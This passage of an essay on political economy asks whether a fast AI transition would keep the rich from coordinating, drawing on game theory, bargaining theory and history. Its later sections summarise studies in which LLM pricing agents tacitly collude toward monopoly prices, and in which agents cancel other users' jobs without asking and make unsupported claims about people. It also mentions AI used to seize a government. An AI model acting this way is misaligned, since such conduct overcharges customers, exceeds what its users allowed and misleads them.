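Everyone in the game earns 90 cents if all pick 7 and 30 cents if all pick 1, but a player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by free riding, because a player who picks a lower number than the others reduces his own earnings too. The only difficulty is being sure that the others will also pick 7. The eight donors who each had to put in $50 million faced the same problem, since each had to be sure that the others would contribute.

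A player choosing between 7 and 1 should pick 7 only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that everyone else will. In a pair, the partner has to be at least 50 percent likely to pick 7. In a group of 12, if the players decide independently, each of the other 11 has to be at least 94 percent likely to pick it.

Earlier experiments had found that large groups hardly ever manage this. By the fifth round, 86 percent of pairs had settled on 7, but only 18 percent of groups of three had. In all 14 groups of eight or more people, at least one person was picking 1.

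Weber started some groups with 12 players and others with two. The smaller groups grew to 12, nearly always by one player at a time, in sessions of 22 rounds. Newcomers to some of these growing groups saw the lowest number from every earlier round, while newcomers to the others knew nothing about those rounds.

| How the group got to 12 players | Groups | Lowest choice still above 1 in the fourth round with 12 | Everyone picked 7 with 12 |
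|---|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grew from 2, newcomers saw the record | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Grew from 2, newcomers didn't see it | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The one group in the top row that was still above 1 fell to 1 later, so none of the groups that started large stayed above 1. Weber had only seventeen groups, and when he counted each as a single observation, the evidence that the informed groups did better than those that started with 12 was only suggestive. In a related experiment, a participant in each group acted as manager and decided how fast the group grew. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and effort dropped. Two of them started again, added people more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7.

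This gives the reply some support. A fast transition could create hundreds of new AI fortunes within a year or two. Their owners would arrive together, like the players in the groups that started at full size, and some might know very little about who had kept promises in the past.

But "slow" in this experiment meant 22 rounds in a single session. Watching others cooperate several times helped, so calendar time matters only if it limits how often people can do that. Rich people who dealt with one another every week would get through 22 rounds in about five months.

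The students also couldn't talk to each other, though Weber notes that large groups find the game difficult even when they can. In the game, one player can ruin the result for everybody, and few political projects are that fragile. The campaign against California's wealth tax succeeded although most of the state's billionaires gave it nothing. A plot to overturn an election is closer to Weber's game, because one judge or general can ruin it by refusing to take part or by revealing it. A pact to keep computing power away from newcomers is also closer, since one supplier who breaks it may be enough to make it fail.

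Weber's players had to accept whoever came next on the schedule, but real people can choose their partners. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, ran a similar game in which players could leave a group, groups could merge, and larger groups earned more. In most of their communities, large groups with high effort prevailed. Small "seed" groups set a norm of full effort, and people who had doubted it at first came to accept it. A handful of committed billionaires could recruit others in the same way.

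### If nobody knows who will end up rich

Suppose two owners of AI companies expect one of them to win a market worth $1 trillion, and both think the odds are even. If they agree to split it, each gets $500 billion for certain, which anyone who dislikes risk would prefer to a coin toss for the whole market. Not knowing who will win makes this deal easier to reach. The elite in Lizzeri and Persico's paper favoured giving more people the vote for a similar reason.

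Now suppose two owners are competing for a market worth $1 trillion, and each privately believes that he has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it. Each expects to make $700 billion without a deal, so their expectations add up to $1.4 trillion, more than the market is worth. Unless an owner is very averse to risk, he will turn down an equal split, which would give him only $500 billion.

They could avoid this by comparing what they know, but the political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rivals often can't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own untested army. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have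 hurt its chances by revealing how it planned to win.

An AI company with an excellent unreleased model would have the same difficulty. Its rivals would discount an announcement, because a company with a mediocre model could make the same one. Showing them the model would be more convincing but might help them copy it. Fearon argues that a message of this kind persuades people only if sending it involves a sacrifice or risk that a weaker party would be unwilling to accept, and such signals can start the conflict they are supposed to prevent. A fast transition makes the problem worse, because evidence about who was ahead in March may be useless by September.

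A fast transition is a serious obstacle to the rich agreeing on how to divide up a market or who will run the country, but only a small one to their agreeing to defend their wealth. Someone who doesn't know whether he will have $10 billion or $100 billion in three years still knows that he would rather not pay 5 percent of it in tax.

Ignorance also becomes less of an obstacle over time. Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side has a fairly accurate idea of how strong and determined the other is, so if they still can't settle, something else must be stopping them.

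### When power moves faster than anyone can pay

Fearon and Powell both think the problem is often one of commitment. Consider a state that is strong today but expects to be weaker than its rival in ten years. The rival wants to avoid a war, so it offers generous terms forever. But nothing will stop the rival from demanding better terms once it is stronger, so the declining state may attack while it is still strong. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" rather than a later invasion.

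Fearon's main example is July 1914. German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, which would let Russia press harder in the Balkans and weaken Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gladly promised restraint in return for peace, but everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. War can break out this way even if neither side misunderstands the other or is unusually greedy.

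Powell shows that the same mechanism appears in models of coups, civil wars and revolutions, so it doesn't depend on armies or borders. It could divide the rich during an AI transition. People who own oil fields, office blocks, banks and newspapers have friends in government now, but the owners of AI companies may soon have far more money than all of them. The people with older fortunes could use their influence while it lasts, for example by campaigning to break up the AI companies or tax their shares. An AI owner might offer them a share of his future gains to leave him alone, but they would have reason to doubt that he would still pay in ten years.

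An invented example shows how much speed matters. Two groups of rich people dispute a prize that yields 1 a year. Both value a payment next year at 0.9 of a payment today, so the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A fight permanently destroys a fifth of the prize, leaving 8 for the winner. The group whose power is declining would win a fight today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to it.

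Peace therefore has to offer the declining side at least 4.8. The most it can receive this year is the entire prize, which is 1. For later years, assume as Fearon does that the rising side makes the demands. It will leave the declining side with just enough to make another fight pointless. If *q* is the declining side's chance of winning from next year onwards, a fight will then be worth 8*q*, so peace today is worth at most

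1 + 0.9 × 8*q*

If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.55, peace can give it up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, and a deal holds. If its chance falls to 0.3, peace can give it at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16, so it fights. The deal fails once the chance drops below about 0.53. A drop of just over seven percentage points in one year is enough to cause a fight, even though both sides know that fighting will destroy 2 of the 10.

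This threshold depends heavily on who bargains better later. Powell assumes the rising side offers the most it could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could get by fighting. The declining side then receives 2 + 8*q* from next year onwards, because it also keeps the 2 that a fight would have destroyed. A deal is possible until the declining side's chance of winning a fight falls below about 0.28.

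| Declining side's chance of winning next year | Most that peace offers if the rising side keeps the savings | Most that peace offers if the declining side keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.96 | 6.76 |
| 0.40 | 3.88 | 5.68 |
| 0.30 | 3.16 | 4.96 |
| 0.20 | 2.44 | 4.24 |

Any figure below 4.8 means a fight. Powell's general condition for a breakdown covers the more generous case:

*δM*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

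Here *δ* is the discount factor and *B* is the value of the whole prize. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and declining sides could each get by fighting now, and *M*₁′ is what the rising side could get by fighting next year. The left-hand side measures how quickly power is shifting, and the right-hand side is what both sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the right-hand side is 10 − (3.2 + 4.8) = 2. If the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.2, *M*₁′ is 6.4 and the left-hand side is 2.56, so bargaining breaks down.

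The same loss of power does much less damage if it takes longer. Suppose the declining side's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over five years, by six percentage points a year. A deal then holds even if the rising side drives the hardest possible bargain. The rising side has to give the declining side 91 percent of the prize in the first year, slightly less each year after that, 72 percent in the fifth year, and only 24 percent from then on. A slow shift lets the rising side spread this compensation over several years, whereas if the whole shift happens in one year, it has only one year's prize to offer.

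This is the best argument for premise 4. The two sides could agree on terms right away and still fight, because neither would trust the other to keep them. The argument therefore depends little on how long negotiations take.

Even if a fast transition prevents a deal between old money and AI owners, the displaced may not be much better off. In the example, whoever wins the fight keeps the whole prize permanently. A failed deal could leave a smaller group with more power than either side would have had under the deal, and a single owner with a large enough lead might not need a deal at all.

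Shifting power also may not often cause fights by itself. Fearon doesn't think it alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He mentions political scientist Jack Levy's view that fear of decline is rarely enough to start a war. The example also exaggerates by allowing only peace or an all-out fight, while rich people who fall out over a tax can have a limited quarrel and stop.

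### The advantage of acting first

Power can also shift because one side hesitates. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Repeated dealing, which can hold a cartel together, doesn't help here because the victim can't punish the man who shot him.

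Suppose the two sides in the example above are evenly matched, but either would have a 0.65 probability of winning if it moved first. Each could then expect 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 from a surprise attack, and no split of a prize worth 10 gives both sides at least 5.2. An AI owner might face a similar problem if the first company to win over the government could have its rivals' licences cancelled.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first was decisive in causing war in 1914, partly because European leaders had already lived at peace with the same weapons. Owners in a fast AI transition could take less reassurance from past peace. Their technology could change every few months, so peace under earlier technology would be poor evidence that the current advantage of striking first wouldn't lead to conflict.

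### Paying in advance

Rich people can get around a commitment problem in a way that states can't, by relying on a court to enforce their agreements. A rising side can also give away part of its new strength before anyone attacks. Fearon compares this with the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

An AI owner could use shares to compensate a declining rival up front. In the case where the declining side's chance falls to 0.3 in one year, that side needs 4.8 − 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.64 immediately to keep the peace, but the prize yields only 1 this year. If the rising side can raise the other 1.64 by borrowing or by handing over part of its company, both sides are better off. A state can't easily raise money against the power it expects to have in ten years, but a founder can, because investors buy shares in AI companies for what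 they may be worth later.

Shareholders depend on courts to protect their shares. In a country with reliable judges, the old and new rich could probably use shares to settle most quarrels over money, which considerably weakens the case for premise 4. But courts can't enforce illegal bargains, or protect deals between American and Chinese owners that either government could cancel.

Some things are also hard to hand over safely. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and war followed. Powell reports Fearon's surprising result that if each small concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides never fight, and the stronger one keeps asking for a little more. The danger arises when a single concession shifts power sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. A deal to share computing power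 could carry the same danger if a certain number of chips were enough to train an AI system that outclassed every other.

### Lobbies that exist and threats with a date

The rich could work through organisations they already have. Members of the Business Roundtable and Building a Better California already have a record of who paid and who didn't. In Weber's experiment, groups did best when they started small and newcomers could see such a record. An AI founder who joined one of these organisations would therefore find it much easier to reach an agreement than one who had to assemble 12 strangers.

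This inference rests on games that students played for cents, and no experiment has tested it on lobbies. An organisation's habits also may not carry over to a new purpose. Chief executives who have cooperated for years on the corporate tax rate have learned very little about whether they could trust one another with control of an AI system.

A visible threat can also save time, because people can see what they have to agree on and by when. Russia's bankers and California's billionaires both had an election date to work towards. Weber's players had no such deadline, and nobody was threatening to take what they had.

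Campaigns against a tax also avoid the commitment problem almost entirely. A donor pays now, the vote takes place on a fixed day, and if the tax is defeated, everyone who would have owed it benefits at once, so nobody has to believe a promise about what Brin will do with his power in 2035. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for wealth defence, where divided people can act together quickly without trusting each other for long. It is stronger for agreements that have to last, such as a plan to rule the country together or a promise by AI owners to keep sharing their gains.

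### Would AI agents reach a deal faster?

The technology that speeds up the transition could also speed up bargaining. A billionaire's AI agent could talk to a hundred other agents in an afternoon and try out thousands of compromises. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where AI agents beat people on speed or cost. It warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is good enough.

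The clearest sign that AI agents can cooperate for their owners' benefit comes from pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw both prices after every round but couldn't send messages. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate. The agents still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

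Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated that profit mattered most, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

Fish and colleagues also looked at why this happened. The agents wrote notes to themselves, some of which warned against starting a price war. To test whether those warnings mattered, the researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, much as cartel members punish a cheat.

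The first experiments used GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the main one with GPT-5.2, and the agents set an average price of 1.79. The competitive price would have been 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92, so the average price was about 70 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Average profit was only about 43 percent of the way.

AI systems can collude on prices faster and more cheaply than people can form a cartel, and their owners don't have to know. Two shopkeepers could each use an AI system in good faith and end up overcharging their customers together. Regulators are not inclined to accept that as an excuse. An American antitrust official said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

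But pricing is an unusually easy kind of cooperation. There were only two agents, and each could see immediately if the other cheated and respond in the next round. Both also wanted a high price, whereas rich people dividing power or computing capacity have to agree that some of them will get less.

AI agents do much worse at that. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users who had to share something scarce, and compared giving each user a separate AI agent with having a single agent serve everybody. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result and the single agent achieved 64 percent. When the separate agents couldn't communicate, they achieved 7 percent.

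Larger teams did worse, as in Weber's game. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82 percent of agents acted in teams of four, but only 25 percent acted in teams of 16. Some models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

In another setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did. The message containing the request nearly always reached the agent that made the final purchase, but in a third to a half of cases that agent bought before seeing it. Here the agents failed because they moved too fast. With Claude Opus 5, blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed attempts, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent.

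A billionaire might also hesitate to trust an AI agent to negotiate over his fortune. In more than half of these team attempts with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. The exact share is uncertain because another AI model judged the claims, and nobody checked its judgments against human opinion.

*Worse Together* compares teams of AI agents with one shared agent, not with people bargaining for themselves, so it can't show whether 16 billionaires would agree more slowly with AI agents than without them. It does suggest that they would do better to hire one AI mediator than 16 AI negotiators. Paliskara and colleagues also found that adding a lead agent to direct the others helped at every team size. Groups of four and eight did better than the single agent when the lead was told to put the most valuable jobs first. But somebody had decided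 in advance what counted as valuable, which is most of what rich people with different aims would argue about.

Similar agents may also make the same choice when they need to make different ones. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a choice of roads and warned them that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

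*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that when nine agents of the same kind had to share capacity, giving each a different number helped some models spread out. One model's average completions rose from 6.00 to 7.25, but another model made the same choice whatever numbers it received. If most rich people used agents built on the same few models, the agents might find it easy to keep prices high together but hard to split anything up.

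These failures may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that most teams of AI agents have so far relied on clever instructions, but that developers will increasingly train agents to cooperate. In a third setting in *Worse Together*, a fully booked clinic had to find room for urgent patients. With Claude Opus 5, better instructions alone raised the separate agents' success rate there from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. But agents that cooperate well for one employer may still struggle when they serve rivals, and none of these experiments had agents negotiate a lasting contract between people whose power was changing.

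An AI mediator that both sides believed was honest might help more with the problem of private information than with the speed of the transition. It could inspect two companies' secret models and tell the owners only which was ahead, so neither would have to show the other his model to prove his strength. That would remove one of the reasons Fearon gives for why bargains fail.

Faster negotiators wouldn't make anyone keep a promise. The deal in the shifting-power example fails even though negotiating takes no time and each side knows everything about the other. An AI system might save the deal by holding the prize and distributing the agreed shares, whatever the stronger side later wanted. The weaker side would then have to be sure that its rival couldn't take over or reprogram that system, which is hard to guarantee when the rival is the company that builds the best AI.

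## Would speed hurt the rich more than the people who might resist them?

Premise 4 counts only the time the rich would lose. A fast transition would also give displaced people less time to see what was happening, and legislatures less time to respond. If the rich needed six months to organise and their opponents needed four years, a two-year transition would favour the rich, however divided they were.

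### How long each side needs

In past cases, the time each side needed has varied widely. Russia's bankers united within months, while American executives took most of the 1970s to do so. In East Germany in 1989, protests in Leipzig grew from about a thousand people in early September to some 70,000 on 9 October, and the government opened the Berlin Wall a month later. British workers who joined the Chartist movement for voting rights in 1838 waited almost 30 years for the Reform Act that let many working men vote.

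Legislatures vary just as much. In March 2020, with COVID-19 closing businesses, the US Congress passed $2.2 trillion of relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. But the extra $600 a week for unemployed people expired after four months, and Congress later restored only $300 a week, which ended in September 2021. The Social Security Act, which came out of the Great Depression, has lasted far longer, but President Roosevelt signed it nearly six years after the 1929 stock market crash.

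Rules for a new technology usually take years. The European Union's AI Act took just over three, and ChatGPT came out partway through, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose AI.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Rich people organise | A few months (Russia, 1996) | Six to ten years (US, 1970s) |
| A mass movement wins a major concession | About two months (East Germany, 1989) | Almost 30 years (Britain, 1838 to 1867) |
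| A legislature helps people who lose their jobs | Two weeks, temporarily (US, 2020) | Nearly six years, permanently (US, 1929 to 1935) |
| Lawmakers regulate a technology | Just over three years (EU AI Act) | Over six years until the rules applied (EU data protection law) |
| The next scheduled election arrives | Up to two years (US House) | Up to five years (British House of Commons) |

These are famous cases, not averages, but they show that neither side is always faster. Elections are the hardest step to speed up, at least in the US, where the law fixes their dates.

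A side that is content with the existing rules also doesn't need to act quickly, so speed hurts whichever side needs new ones. If AI makes workers unnecessary and no wealth tax exists, owners win without doing anything while their opponents struggle to pass a law. But if a good tax is already in force and elections work, the owners need to change the rules.

### Why a brief threat can win lasting rights

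Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that Western elites gave poorer people the vote because the elites feared revolution and couldn't buy it off, even though the new voters would probably raise the elites' taxes. Poor people are usually too disorganised to overthrow a government, but they might manage it in some years, such as during a depression or after a lost war. The rich could offer them money, but would have no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed. This is the same commitment problem that divides rich groups. Giving poor people the vote solves it, because they can then set the taxes themselves.

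Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, quote the Chartist J. R. Stephens, who in 1839 called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". A frightened government might have given workers more food that year, but the vote gave them a way to get it every year.

An invented example shows when payments are enough to prevent a revolt. A poor person has $10,000 a year without help, and $30,000 in a year when the government taxes the rich as heavily as it can. A revolt would destroy much of the economy but leave each poor person with $20,000 a year from then on. If a dollar next year is again worth 90 cents now, the revolt is worth ten times $20,000, or $200,000, to each of them.

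Suppose the rich pay only in years when a revolt is possible, and *q* is the chance of that in any future year. In thousands of dollars, a poor person who doesn't revolt this year can expect an income worth

30 + 0.9 × 100 + 180*q* = 120 + 180*q*

The first two terms are one good year followed by $10,000 a year, and the third is the value of the extra $20,000 in later good years. The total exceeds 200 only if *q* is above 0.44. So payments can satisfy people who will soon be dangerous again, but people who may never get another chance need a lasting concession.

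This implies, oddly, that a strong movement may win money instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think it explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state in the nineteenth century without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they have since corrected the proposition containing the cut-off, so the exact number is less reliable than the reasoning.

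The evidence that protest precedes democracy is fairly good. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written when Acemoglu and Robinson shared the Nobel prize, cites Daniel Treisman's study of 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Popular mobilisation came before 75 to 84 percent of them. But Treisman thinks rulers deliberately chose democracy in only a third of the cases and lost control through their own mistakes in most of the others. The Academy replies that his definition of a mistake is extremely wide.

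Researchers also disagree about Britain, the theory's main example. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, telling Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread him. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, finds that the evidence doesn't support the claim that riots by rural labourers in 1830 helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832.

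The theory's central claim about rulers' promises has failed at least one direct test. If payments are a substitute for political rights, peasants who could organise should have gained most from doing so where they had no representation. Broadstreet's *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy* reports the opposite in data on school building in nineteenth-century Russia. So popular pressure often matters, but perhaps not because rulers need a way to make their promises believable.

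### What if the threat ended for good?

In the theory, the threat of revolt comes and goes. Reliable AI police and soldiers could permanently end displaced people's ability to threaten revolt, a loss the poor of 1832 never faced.

Suppose everyone knows that revolt will be impossible from next year. In the example, *q* is then zero, so the promise of payments is worth $120,000 to the displaced and a revolt is worth $200,000. They therefore have a strong reason to demand something lasting while they can still revolt.

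The vote might not last long enough. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. If the rich could cancel elections once revolt was impossible, the vote would also bring one year at $30,000 and then $10,000 a year, making it worth no more than the payments. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

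Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain that democracies nevertheless tend to survive because people build parties and unions that they will fight to keep, and because the majority may gain more control over the army. AI would weaken both protections. A union whose members have no jobs can't strike, and control of an automated army depends on who can give it orders. Displaced workers would therefore do better to demand control over those systems, or shares in AI companies, than to rely on the vote alone. The value of those shares would also depend on how well the courts protected them.

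Owners might also become more willing to use force. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industrialists have historically resisted democracy less than landowners have, because unrest hurts them more and they have less to fear from taxation. Factory owners need their workers to cooperate, and machines and skills are harder to tax than land. AI owners would resemble landowners in both respects, since they wouldn't need workers' cooperation and data centres, like land, are hard to move to avoid tax.

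In a slow transition the rich could end the threat without provoking a revolt. Suppose police automation steadily reduces the value of a revolt to each displaced person from $200,000 to $100,000 over 20 years. The rich can prevent a revolt by giving each displaced person an income of $24,500 in the first year, falling gradually to $15,000 in the twentieth. From then on the displaced get $10,000 a year and can do nothing about it. A revolt would not have made them better off than waiting at any point.

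Payments won't prevent resistance if the threat of it disappears too quickly. In this example, if the threat disappears in less than about seven years, at some point even $30,000 a year is too little to make waiting worthwhile. A fast transition therefore gives the displaced a stronger motive to act than a slow one, as long as they realize that the payments can later stop. If they don't, they will accept the payments and find out when it is too late to act.

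### Institutions that can't speed up

As a thought experiment, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compresses the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. Events would speed up but people would still think and talk at their usual pace, as if they were living through the actual century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

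Billionaires would also struggle to keep up with a fast transition, because they too think at human speed. But the head of a company can make a decision alone, and may have access to the best AI models before anyone else does. A legislature needs hundreds of people to vote, and its members serve fixed terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company before better AI existed to help stop them. Whoever seized power might then own the more capable AI that came later.

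Some safeguards are therefore easier to adopt early. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. Once it becomes clear who could do so, those people will have a reason to resist any rule against it.

It is tempting to work out a deadline. Suppose AI owners receive 2 percent of a country's income at the end of 2026, their share doubles every year, and no law can restrain them once it reaches 32 percent. That takes four years. If voters and lawmakers need three years to respond, they have to start by the end of 2027. A claim that the chance to correct course closes around 2027 has to rest on a calculation of this kind, and small changes to the assumptions move the date a long way:

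| Change to the assumptions | Latest time to start |
|---|---|
| None | End of 2027 |
| The owners' share doubles every two years | End of 2031 |
| Laws stop working at 16 percent | End of 2026 |
| The response takes five years | End of 2025, already too late |

The deadline depends most on the growth rate, and nobody knows what that will be. The threshold is also a guess, but an error in it changes the date less. Even an early start might not be enough, because lobbyists could weaken a law after it passed. But the calculation also treats the owners as a single bloc whose power grows smoothly, so it can't show whether divisions among the rich would protect anyone. Rival companies might support a law against the leader, as some AI donors supported regulation in 2026.

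### Would sudden job loss unite people?

Displacing workers slowly tends to split them. If AI replaces translators this year, illustrators next year and accountants three years later, each group is a small minority when it loses its work, and everyone else gets cheaper services. Translators who complain may be told they should have retrained. If all three groups lose their jobs within a few months, nobody can plausibly blame them, and they want the same help at the same time.

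A shared grievance can also turn into open protest suddenly. The economist Timur Kuran explained how in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an essay on the revolutions in Eastern Europe. People who hate their government often hide it, because protesting alone is dangerous. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before he will join.

In an example close to Kuran's own, ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first protests whatever happens, but nobody else will join just one person. Suppose one of the people with a threshold of 2 loses his job and becomes willing to join a single protester. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. One person's small change of mind has produced a revolution, even though an opinion poll the day before would have shown hardly any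 open opposition.

Kuran cites a survey taken after the East German revolution, in which 76 percent of respondents said it had completely surprised them. Rulers are as surprised as everyone else, so they have little time to prepare. Mass job loss could lower thousands of people's thresholds for protesting at once, and unemployed people no longer risk being fired for protesting.

AI surveillance could also prevent this by revealing what people privately think, and police could then arrest those with the lowest thresholds. In the example, arresting the first protester keeps the other nine at home. An uprising also achieves little if its members want different things or have no plan for governing.

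In a democracy, people don't need to risk arrest to be heard. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht expects rapid automation to meet strong political resistance, and compares office workers with American dockworkers, whose union blocked the automation of ports even though they were a small group in a few places. Displaced office workers would be richer, more numerous, more widely spread and more visible. People who still had jobs might join them out of fear, and Leicht warns that politicians could direct that fear at scapegoats.

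The comparison also shows that a fast transition could take away people's leverage. The dockworkers' strike in October 2024 closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days because the ports still couldn't run without them. People have the most leverage when they know that AI will soon replace them but it hasn't yet. In a slow transition that period might last ten years, although many people may feel no urgency. In a fast one it might last a few months, which is too short to build a union from nothing.

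Research on past job losses gives mixed support to the idea that displaced workers would unite. In *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013), Yotam Margalit followed the same Americans through the recession that began in 2007. Those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, especially Republicans, but the change faded as people found work again. After an AI transition, many would not find work, so the change might last.

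Slower job losses have divided people politically. *Importing Political Polarization?* (David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines elections from 2000 to 2016 in American areas that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition. Mostly white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while counties where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Premise 2 therefore applies to the displaced as much as to the rich.

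Sudden loss also may not make people fight. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, the factory on which nearly everyone depended closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there soon afterwards and found mostly resignation. People had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though borrowing had become free, and many lost interest in politics.

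Germans reacted to the same depression by changing how they voted. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932. Unemployed workers were more likely to turn to the Communists, so the crisis strengthened two parties that fought each other. Germany was a dictatorship within a year of that election, so a quick political reaction can destroy the institutions that displaced people most need.

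These cases suggest that sudden job loss gives people a reason to act, but not a shared demand or leaders to follow. Existing organisations can provide both, just as existing lobbies save the rich time. A party with members in every town and a tax bill already drafted could use public anger within weeks. Without such an organisation, the most likely result is something like the relief of 2020, which arrived quickly and then expired.

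### Speed and organisation together

An organised opposition here means parties, unions or other groups that have members, money and an agreed programme before most of the job losses happen. The table assumes that elections still work when the transition begins.

| | Organised opposition | Unorganised opposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast transition** | Job losses bring a wave of supporters to groups that can use them. They could win lasting taxes or shares in AI companies, if an election comes before AI has replaced soldiers and police. | Protests may win emergency payments, but probably not lasting rights. Owners can keep their gains without agreeing on much, because no new law threatens them. |
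| **Slow transition** | Both sides have time to build alliances and pass laws. The displaced can win safeguards early, but the rich can also settle their differences and weaken those safeguards later. | Workers lose their jobs one occupation at a time and blame different people. The rich can buy peace with payments that shrink as the threat of revolt fades. |

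## Could a few people with AI act without the rest of the rich?

Divisions among the rich protect the public best against acts that need many people, such as overturning an election or keeping soldiers loyal against mass opposition. AI could remove that protection by letting one company or one president do these things almost alone. It would then not matter how divided everyone else was or how slowly they reached agreement. The danger therefore depends on the size of the minimum coalition, the smallest set of people who have to cooperate for someone to take or hold power.

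### Why coups have needed many people

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. Officers don't want to shoot their colleagues or lose their own men for a lost cause, so each mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. Singh rejects the familiar ideas that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

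In an invented example, an officer prefers the government to the plotters. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to him if the government survives and 6 if the coup succeeds, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he backs it when

6*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > 0.625

In an army made up entirely of such officers, everyone would rather keep the government, but they will all abandon it if each is confident enough that the others will. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and coups, concludes in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a minority of the armed forces can win if the majority who oppose it don't know they are the majority. So even without AI, Alexander's reassurance that nobody can assemble 51 percent of the powerful is weaker than it sounds.

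Divisions among elites still help to stop a coup. If governors, judges and newspaper owners denounce a coup on the first day, an officer who gave it a 70 percent chance of succeeding might lower that to 50 percent and stay loyal.

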